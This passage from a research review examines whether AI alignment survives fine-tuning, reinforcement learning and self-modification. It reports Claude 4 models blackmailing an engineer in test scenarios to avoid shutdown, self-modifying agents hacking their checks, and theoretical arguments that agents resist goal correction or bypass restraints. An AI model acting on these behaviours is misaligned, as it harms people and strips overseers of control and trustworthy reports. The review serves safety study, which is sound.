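The networks were small, and the researchers mostly trained them on narrower versions of familiar data. Behaviour could also move back towards pretraining while the weights move in some other direction. But the experiments show that training can quickly hide an ability and leave it intact for a long time, which is enough to make the training easy to undo. The idea that further training adds only a thin layer over pretrained abilities therefore explains most of the evidence for elasticity, with fewer assumptions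 than the idea that a spring-like force pulls models back.

### Safety lost to harmless training

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a customer's fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the training examples are harmless and the customer has no bad intent. Later work has confirmed this in newer models.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and answers. After training on a random selection of these examples, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 12.7% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 2.1%, and Llama-3.1-8B complied with 9.8%, up from 3.2%. Training only on examples that called for moderate changes to the model raised the rates less, to 5.8% and 4.9%.

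The examples that called for the largest changes did the most damage, but they also left the models closer to their pretrained versions. For Qwen, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on the moderate ones. Bach and colleagues take this as support for elasticity, but the figures only compare kinds of example and do not show that training as a whole moved the model back towards its pretrained version. The researchers also tested directly for reversal by checking whether the adjustments pointed from the fine-tuned weights towards the pretrained ones. They found modest correlations in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

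The most damaging examples tended to ask for very short answers, such as a category or a fact, from models that had learned to answer at length. Teaching a model to be brief may undo part of its chat training because its refusals and its conversational style depend on some of the same weights. If so, the model's move towards its pretrained state would be a side effect of learning to be brief, and examples that matched its existing style would do less harm.

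Harmless training can also weaken one part of a model's alignment and leave another unchanged. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points. Qwen, which can reason before it answers, showed a drop of 31 points in tests with its reasoning switched off. Neither model became clearly more self-interested, meaning more inclined to seek resources or influence beyond what a task needed. The refusal figures come from only 35 requests, and Kaplan had not planned the comparison in advance. If they are right, further training does not return a model's whole character to an earlier state.

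### Reasoning that leaves human language behind

After long reinforcement learning, some reasoning models write notes to themselves that people struggle to read. This is evidence against a strong pull from pretraining, which would tend to keep their language recognisably human. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

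Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trace models' drift from human language to what developers reward. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a program scores the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. They prove that a model can then drift any distance from human language without losing reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because the model has to keep predicting a fixed set of written examples.

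They also prove that a fixed limit on drift always limits the reward a model can earn. Their definition of drift is broad, so this doesn't show that the most capable models must become unreadable. They measure drift as the KL divergence of the model's reasoning and answers from those of people. Suppose people get a problem right half the time. A model that gets it right 99% of the time has a divergence of about 1.6, and one that gets it right 99.99% of the time has a divergence of about 3.9, even if both explain themselves in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the change can lie entirely in the answers. They argue that if a model gave correct answers after human-style wrong reasoning, its words would have changed their meaning, but a model could also reach better answers through clear and correct reasoning.

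Rewarding only the answer lets a model's reasoning drift away from readable language but doesn't cause the drift, since readable and unreadable reasoning that reach the same answer earn the same reward. Sullivan and Koller suggest that unusual language appears when a model has to discover a new way of solving problems. If the model already learned a good method in pretraining, reinforcement learning only has to make it use that method more often.

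They tested this on school mathematics problems with three small pretrained models, using five training runs for each model and method. Qwen often solved the problems at the start but then kept writing new ones, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none at the start and had more to learn. The researchers measured how readable the reasoning was by giving parts of it, without the question, to three other models and asking them to guess the final answer.

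The readers could follow Llama and Gemma less well after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even when the two versions solved about the same number of problems. There was almost no difference for Qwen. Separate runs of Llama or Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning, which suggests that they had drifted in different directions. A common pull from pretraining should have kept them together. However, the supervised runs all learned to copy the same human solutions, so some of the contrast was to be expected. The readers were also small models, and none of the reasoning became as obscure as the worst examples from leading systems.

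Pretraining has a more limited role in these results than it does under elasticity. It provides the methods and language a model starts with, and the model keeps them as long as they earn as much reward as any others it finds.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Further training can also change behaviour unrelated to the training task. As Kaplan recounts, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to say in response to unrelated questions that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as serving an educational purpose.

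Kaplan measured a similar change by mixing harmful medical advice into the correct advice in varying proportions. Every version received the same number of examples on the same questions. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that declined unneeded resources or influence, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

| Share of advice that was harmful | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
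|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The amount of training was the same throughout, so the harmful content must have caused the difference. This counts against the idea that a model reverts to its pretraining whenever it is trained further. Pretraining may still supply the behaviour that appears. Web text contains reckless and hostile characters as well as careful ones, and training on bad advice may make the model more likely to write as one of the reckless ones. Some interpretability research supports this account, as it has found internal features for misaligned "personas" that help control the effect. On that account, the new data affect which of the behaviours learned in pretraining appear.

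The two Qwen columns describe the same weights. With 75% harmful advice, the model seemed unchanged when it could reason first, but was 30 points worse when it could not. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, removed about four-fifths of the change at that dose. Kaplan also checked whether the reasoning showed bad intentions even when the answers were good, and found the reasoning about as well aligned as the answers.

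Reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to influence its answers again. Alternatively, because the harmful examples contained no reasoning, they may have mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers immediately. In both cases, a setting that the operator controls affects whether the earlier or later training prevails. Dayan and colleagues similarly conjectured that planning protects an animal's trained responses but habit does not. In Qwen, however, reasoning protected what the model had learned before the latest round of training, including what it learned long after pretraining.

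*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for caution about how robust emergent misalignment is. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice misaligned the model, but about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this, and it then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. This apparently strong return to its earlier state depended largely on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. They also did not find the sudden internal shift that earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment.

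Rao and colleagues tested only one model, and they do not deny that the effect exists. They also used the same eight questions as the original study, with 50 answers to each. Kaplan argues that collecting more answers does not add independent questions, and that eight questions are too few to detect a small change in one model. The effects Kaplan reports are far too large to dismiss for that reason. The problem with answer length matters more for claims about how quickly a model returns to an earlier state, including Huang and colleagues' finding that misaligned models recover rapidly. A model that switches from short answers to long ones may seem to have changed its values when it has mostly changed its format.

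## Whether a tendency installed earlier lasts longer

If later training changes a language model only superficially, developers might make safe behaviour last by teaching it earlier. A model trained on text about careful AI systems throughout pretraining could build much of its other learning on that material, so a customer's fine-tuning would have more to undo. Several research groups have now trained models in this way. But moving a lesson into pretraining usually also means including more examples of it, in more kinds of text, so the timing may not be the reason it lasts.

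### Stories about well-behaved AI

Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. For one model, they replaced the roughly 9% of documents that their filter linked to AI. For two others, they added invented research papers, news stories, lectures and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training text. These documents showed AIs choosing well in high-stakes situations for one model and choosing badly for the other.

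Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals. The model trained on ordinary web text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% without the text about AI, 9% with the good examples and 51% with the bad ones. On questions that had no matching documents, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference.

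All the models then received the same later training on about two million conversations and a set of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary web text. The later training narrowed the gap between these two models from about 36 points to between 22 and 29, depending on the instructions, so more than half of the effect remained.

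However, the later training did little to oppose what the model had learned earlier. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power-seeking. Training often doesn't change a habit that is irrelevant to the task, regardless of when the model learned it.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The misalignment rates stayed roughly the same, which counts against elasticity. But this was also true of the model trained on ordinary web text, so the test doesn't show that the effects of early training last longer than those of later training. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, and the good examples didn't consistently protect them.

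### The same examples near the end

Some of the models read the invented documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of training before the conversations. Others read them only in an extra stage that made up the final 1%. Both groups read about 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth of the amount read by the models that saw them throughout. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The later figures come from models that had no instructions about their character.

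| Documents added | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Good examples, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Good examples, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Good examples, final 1% only | 1% | 15% |
| Bad examples, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Bad examples, final 1% only | 74% | 46% |

The model that read the bad examples throughout ended up better behaved than the model that got no extra documents, while the models that read them late stayed much worse. If early lessons lasted longest, the bad examples should have done the most lasting harm to the first model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

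The good examples fit the claim better. The model trained on them throughout changed least during later training and finished with the lowest rate, but a model given a small dose at the very end finished within two points of it. The fairest comparison of timing is between the two late doses, which contained the same number of tokens. The later dose of good examples did better, while timing made little difference for the bad ones. This comparison is still imperfect because the documents made up half of the final stage but only about 1% of midtraining. Each row also comes from a single training run, because repeating pretraining is expensive.

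A larger test gave mostly negative results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers added about 340 million tokens of the same documents after pretraining to a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the original questions, the good examples still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but by less than before. In more realistic tests, such as coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, models trained on good examples did not differ consistently from those trained on bad ones. Further reinforcement learning affected the results more than the documents did. This weakens the practical case for such documents, but OpenAI added them late and in a fairly small quantity, so spreading more of them through pretraining might still work better.

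### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages so that a model could learn about dangerous subjects along with the reasons for caution. They turned moderately unsafe pages into safer text with added context, and the worst pages into refusals and educational articles. They used one prompt to generate conversations in which a parent explains a sensitive subject to a middle-school child. They then trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on this material.

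Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared SafeLM with a model of the same size that had ordinary pretraining. Both then received the same safety training, followed by one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. The average success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.16% to 0.80% for SafeLM, and from 2.58% to 14.16% for the other model.

SafeLM is also much less capable. It averaged 27% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 48% for the ordinary model, and did little better than guessing on two of them. A model that can't answer ordinary questions may also fail to answer harmful ones, so some of SafeLM's apparent safety could be due to incompetence.

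In their main experiment, Shang and colleagues used SafeLM as a teacher for the ordinary model. The student wrote its own answers to safety prompts, and at each token SafeLM supplied the probabilities it would have given each possible next token. Training moved the student's probabilities towards SafeLM's, while ordinary conversations helped preserve its other abilities. The student kept its average score of 48%, and the mathematics training raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0.16% to 5.16%. Much of SafeLM's durability therefore doesn't depend on its being a weak model.

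The student learned safety after pretraining, yet kept more of it than the conventionally trained model did. Two similar methods worked much worse. When a student learned from answers that SafeLM had written, the success rate rose from 0.31% to 15.47%. When a student corrected its own answers with the help of a conventionally safety-trained teacher, the rate rose from 1.78% to 15.82%. All three students looked safe before the mathematics training and had learned at the same stage, so the timing of their own safety training can't explain why one stayed safer. Practising on its own answers may have helped that student by exposing it to the mistakes it was likely to make, but it also needed a teacher that corrected them well.

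The advantage was smaller in larger models from another family, where harmful requests succeeded about 12% of the time against the distilled versions after the mathematics training, compared with 17–19% for conventionally trained ones. The advantage disappeared in the 1.7-billion-weight student when harmful answers replaced at least 20% of the mathematics examples. SafeLM itself remained much more resistant, with harmful requests succeeding 23% of the time when a fifth of the examples were harmful. This is some evidence that early training has a benefit the student did not acquire. But SafeLM had also learned from far more safety material, and its weakness may still account for part of the difference.

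The most direct test of timing is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). It used the same kind of rewritten material, introduced either at the start of a 600-billion-token pretraining run or after 20% or 60% of it. Until then, the models trained only on safe web text, and one model trained on nothing else for the whole run. In ordinary use, before any fine-tuning, the models that started on the material after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that never trained on it was the least safe.

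After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the rewritten text at the start of training or 20% of the way through worked best. The earliest start was also best with a search procedure that discarded answers likely to become harmful. But it was not best in every test, even though it gave the model the most rewritten text, so neither starting earlier nor using more of that text always helped.

### Knowledge a model never had

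A model that refuses a dangerous request usually has the knowledge to comply, so its safety depends on its inclination to refuse. Pretraining can also leave a model without that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and the models did about as well on unrelated subjects as a model trained on unfiltered text.

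The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still showed substantial resistance. By comparison, researchers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly weakened conventional safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

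The 305 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the original training text, so a determined developer might succeed with more. But good material on a specialised subject can be scarce and expensive. Fine-tuning can quickly restore a suppressed ability, as it did in the small network that recovered its French, but the filtered models had little old knowledge to restore, so fine-tuning had to build the ability instead. Kuo's kittens raised with rats may be a similar case, since they seem never to have developed a habit of killing rats.

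However, missing knowledge does not make a model cautious. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models used it to answer questions. Combining fine-tuning with such passages defeated every safeguard they tested.

Filtering also worked poorly against a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined a smaller model whose developers had removed toxic and harmful text from its pretraining data. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to manipulate with examples of compliance in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep out precise facts that appear in few documents, but not inclinations that a model can pick up from many kinds of text. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, who reduced misaligned choices much more by adding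 good examples than by removing text about AI.

Shang and colleagues also tried to transfer this ignorance by training a more knowledgeable model to imitate a filtered one. After mathematics training, the imitating model's score on a test of the unwanted biology rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the score of a model that had gone through a conventional forgetting method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But the imitating model had once known the material, and training on mathematics problems is a mild test of whether that knowledge can return. Fine-tuning the model on biology and measuring how fast it relearned would better show whether the knowledge was gone or hidden.

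### Critical periods

An animal that can't see clearly through one eye when young may never see well with it, even after the obstruction is gone. Achille and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar effect in neural networks by training image classifiers on blurred photographs and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks remained less accurate even after much more training on sharp images. The same blur did less harm later in training. Starting with upside-down photographs caused almost no lasting damage, so the effect depended on what the early images lacked.

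Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later found critical periods in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically. The effect therefore doesn't depend on anything unique to animal brains. But Ash and Adams (2020) found that the harm from a poor start can depend on how training continues. Networks trained first on only part of a dataset often ended up less accurate than networks trained on all of it from the beginning. Shrinking the weights and adding some noise before continuing closed this gap in several cases. These studies concern what a network becomes able to recognise, so they are weak evidence about whether an early inclination to refuse will last.

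### Breadth of context

Timing alone is a poor predictor of how long a tendency lasts. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that behaviour installed after pretraining could also survive further safety training. A tendency may last longer if the model learned it in many contexts, because a new task is then more likely to resemble one of them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that fits this explanation. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of their safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests they acted on their own with software tools. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training conversations, misbehaviour in the tests fell substantially, even though the users' requests stayed the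 same and did not require the tools.

The researchers concluded that a model tends to fall back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name, perhaps because it had learned good behaviour partly as something Claude does. Unlike elasticity, the researchers' explanation assumes only that pretraining fills gaps left by later training.

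Variety may not help if the examples have little to do with the test. Tice and colleagues found that adding general fiction about kind and reliable AIs worked much less well than adding the documents about high-stakes choices. They suggest that their small models may have been unable to apply lessons from everyday stories to such choices. Kutasov and colleagues had more success training larger models on fiction in which AIs followed the values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

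None of these experiments fully separates timing, quantity and breadth. A better experiment would give several models the same number of safety examples, mixed with other text in the same proportion, and vary only when in training they appeared. A second set of models would all see that number of examples at the same point in training, but some would see a few situations repeated and others many different ones. The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the same opposing examples and record how quickly each lost the behaviour.

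### Teaching the reasons

Explaining the reason for a lesson could help a model apply it to situations that its training examples don't cover. A model that learns only that it should not delete a company's audit records might treat this as a rule about records. If it also learns that people need a way to discover its mistakes, it has a reason to leave a monitoring program running.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted temptations much like those in their tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers brought it to about 1%. The researchers got a similar result by training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma, using about 1/28 as much text. These conversations were less like the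 tests, but the model trained on them also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour.

These results support teaching reasons, but the answers with reasons were also better written. Claude had revised the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. A fairer comparison would keep the answers equal in quality and length and remove only the explanations.

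The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They report that such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that the models' behaviour improved further during it. This is encouraging evidence of durability, but training that rewards the opposite behaviour would be a much harder test.

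Anthropic has developed the idea further in model spec midtraining, which adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This stage trains the model on varied documents about the principles its developers want it to follow and the reasons for them. Fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the desired behaviour. Those examples can fit several rules, and the earlier documents are meant to help the model learn the intended one. OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

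Giving a model reasons for a behaviour might also make the behaviour easier to change. A model that refuses because an action is dangerous could comply once someone convinces it that there is no danger, while a model with a rigid habit might still refuse. Researchers could test both possibilities by training matched models with and without explanations, then exposing them to misleading arguments and harmful fine-tuning.

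## Whether a system that modifies itself keeps its built-in goals

A pig cannot change its instinct to root, but some AI agents already rewrite their own memory, tools and code, and a few train their own weights on problems they set themselves. Researchers disagree about how this will affect the goals and restraints developers build in. Some expect a capable agent to protect its goals, because an agent that dropped a goal would be less likely to achieve it. Others expect goals to wear away through small errors or as a side effect of changes that improve performance.

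### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI system will protect its goals from change. An agent considering a change to itself has to judge it by the goals it has now. In an example from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an agent that loves books could come to want to burn them. That would be a disaster by its present goals, so it should guard against such a change, but it should welcome one that only made it better at looking after books.

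Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, but unlike hunger, it does not have to be built in. It follows from having almost any goal and appears unless a designer counteracts it.

An agent that can modify itself might change its goals in a few cases. If it is short of storage, it might delete a part of its goals that it never expects to use. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm its own interests, and let its rivals see this desire to deter them from attacking. This change serves the old goals when the agent makes it, but the agent would judge later changes by its new goals, so the desire for revenge could outlast the threat. Finally, an agent might change a goal that refers to itself, such as the goal of having a different goal stored in its memory.

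### Three ways to judge an easier goal

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an early proof that an agent would not choose to change its goal, assuming it modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) dropped that assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and showed that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates its future. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the top score whatever happens.

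Suppose an agent gets one point per win, has 100 games left and would win 60 of them. It can switch to a new goal that gives it a point for every game, win or lose. It would then have no reason to play well and would win only 5. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would evaluate this change differently. A hedonistic agent scores the future by the goal it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present goal but overlooks how the change would affect its play. A realistic agent uses its present goal and predicts that effect correctly.

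| Agent | Expected score if it keeps its goal | Expected score if it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Indifferent, so it may switch by accident |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues studied "realistic" agents, which anticipate the consequences of modifying themselves and judge those consequences by their present goal. They proved that if such an agent starts with the best policy, every later version will act as well by the original goal as the first version would have. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only in agents of this kind.

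The proof does not rule out some dangers. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports its wins, since that would change its evidence but not its goal. It would also protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one, so it would resist its developers' attempts to correct a mistake in the goal. If they had meant it to learn its goals gradually, it might stop itself from learning. And if its desires had already diverged from its built-in reward, as Byrnes expects, it would protect the desires.

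### Rules that an agent only obeys

Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect an agent to keep a constraint that it obeys but does not value. Suppose a trading agent values only profit, and a rule in its code stops it from using leaked information. It makes $80 a day with the rule and could make $100 without it. If the agent can write its own replacement, it has a reason to leave the rule out. But if its goal also counted each day of trading on leaks as a $30 loss, dropping the rule would lower its daily score from 80 to 70. The agent would then have a reason to keep the restraint and pass it on to its successors.

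Omohundro considers two ways to stop an agent from changing itself. A designer could lock it out of its own code or give it a revulsion against editing itself. He expects a powerful agent to try to get around both. It might build a second agent to do what it cannot, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that instead. The revulsion fails even though it is part of the agent's goals, because it covers only one kind of act and the agent can reach the same result in other ways. A restraint should last longer if the agent cares about the harm the restraint is meant to prevent.

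A filter outside the learner has the same weakness as the trading rule, although some learning methods give an agent no incentive to bypass the filter. LeCun's guardrails and Hinton's maternal instinct are less vulnerable because both are meant to be part of the AI's goals.

### How small errors could grow

The proof by Everitt and colleagues assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices are slightly worse than the best. In their model, the agent can receive up to 1 unit of value per step, and each step counts for *g* times as much as the one before, so the total is at most 1/(1 − *g*). Judged from the start, the agent's plan is worse than the best possible plan by at most a small amount *e*.

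A loss that begins at step *t* looks smaller from the start, because the agent multiplies it by *g*^(*t* − 1). A loss of size *L* is therefore compatible with the agent's small error as long as *g*^(*t* − 1) × *L* is no more than *e*. The loss at step *t* can be as large as

*e* / *g*^(*t* − 1),

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − *g*). With *g* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.01, an agent that could earn 10 units might lose about 1 of them after 44 steps and all 10 after 66. It could do this by choosing a series of replacements that behave well for a while and then badly. From the start, the bad behaviour is so far off that it hardly counts.

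Other kinds of error do not grow in this way. An agent that chooses perfectly but whose goal is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step would keep pursuing that slightly wrong goal. It can lose at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 units, and this limit is the same after 66 steps as at the start. The losses from mistaken beliefs about the world and from a mistaken discount also have fixed limits.

This is a worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that real agents would deteriorate. Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. The agent has lost almost nothing by its own discounted standard, so the growing loss matters mainly to people who care more about the distant future than the agent does. Making the agent more patient slows the loss. With *g* = 0.99 and the same *e*, the loss would take more than 900 steps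 to become total.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical system, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most useful changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system began with one coding agent, made of a fixed language model and two simple tools. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive, had that agent study its own test results and edit its own code, and tested the new version on programming problems. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

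This procedure preserves the abilities that the tests measure. Agents entered the archive only if they could still edit code, so that ability was bound to survive, but the scoring did not protect other habits. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but their experiment was a mild test of whether built-in restraints survive. The language model's weights never changed, the agents ran in isolation, and they could not alter the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

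In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the model, which sometimes made up a tool's result instead of running the tool. For example, it might report that a program had passed all its tests when it had not run any. The researchers inserted hidden markers whenever a tool really ran, then checked whether the model had copied them into its own text. They report a case of "objective hacking", in which an agent improved its score without solving the underlying problem. This happened more often when the agents could see the checking code, so the researchers hid it. The system keeps any version that scores well, so behavior that exploits a flaw in the check can spread even if no agent has a lasting goal of cheating.

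Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and this has improved performance in several fields. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one part of a self-improving system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest. An agent's safety would depend more on that part as the agent became able to edit more of itself.

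### Refusals before and after

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured agents' safety before and after changes meant only to make the agents better at their tasks. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned. In another, a search program spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it used the model Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers then asked each agent for harmful code. They also tried simple corrective prompts, which told the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety when it combined answers.

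| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with corrective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither experiment changed the model's weights. Without the stored strategies, Qwen3-Coder-480B refused almost every harmful request, so the strategies had suppressed its refusals without erasing them.

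The workflow may have reduced refusals without changing the model's tendency to refuse. The final workflow wrote three answers and selected one, often favouring the most detailed. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Refusals of the same request are probably correlated, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, a selection step can lower the refusal rate while the model remains just as likely to refuse in each separate answer.

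Other agents in the study did change their weights. Models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them became less safe, although the problems contained nothing harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models that researchers tracked over 200 training steps. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent that trained itself to use a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing websites it had previously avoided. Harmless fine-tuning by a customer can have a similar effect, but these models generated their own training data, so a developer would have had less chance to inspect it.

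Change through memory could be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Some time in the previous ten rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This resembles the superstition that Skinner described in pigeons. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the timing is approximate.

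They also gave seven leading models hand-written memories in which a harmful shortcut had brought success. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, while none of the models did so without the memories. This shows how strongly past successes can influence a model, but the test did not measure how often an agent would collect such memories by itself.

The agents in these experiments are closest to the ignorant agent in the chess example. They kept changes that had helped with their tasks, without any prediction of what else those changes would do. These results do not refute Omohundro's argument, which concerns agents that foresee such effects, but they show that AI systems can modify themselves well before meeting the condition that makes self-modification harmless.

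### Losing a goal during a long task

An agent may also stray from its goal within a single task, without any change to its weights or code. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report* by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the model was told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it kept receiving emails and news articles that favoured profit. They scored drift as the fall, under this pressure, in the share of its budget that went to companies that suited its goal. If a model invested 80% in them without pressure and 60% with it, its drift was 0.2.

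When the models were given only a plain statement of their goal, drift under pressure ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the stated goal and ignore the other goal reduced drift in every case. With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

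In another test, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions, then return to the original goal. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they drifted from that goal. Arike and colleagues link drift to a growing tendency to continue patterns already present in the text.

All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Some of the drift may have been reasonable, since the emails came from the fund's own staff and stakeholders, whose views a human manager might give some weight. The goal came from a prompt, so the experiment tests how well a model keeps to an instruction rather than to a goal built in by training.

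### Drift that nobody sees

Developers can test for unwanted changes and correct them, but these corrections might select for drift that the tests miss. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore this possibility in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, an essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and its tests can't detect misalignment in 100 of them. In each round, 5% of the agents that are still aligned become misaligned, and the company replaces every agent it detects as misaligned. After 20 rounds, about 64 of those 100 agents will be misaligned, even if the tests can detect misalignment in every replacement. All the agents that remain will pass the tests.

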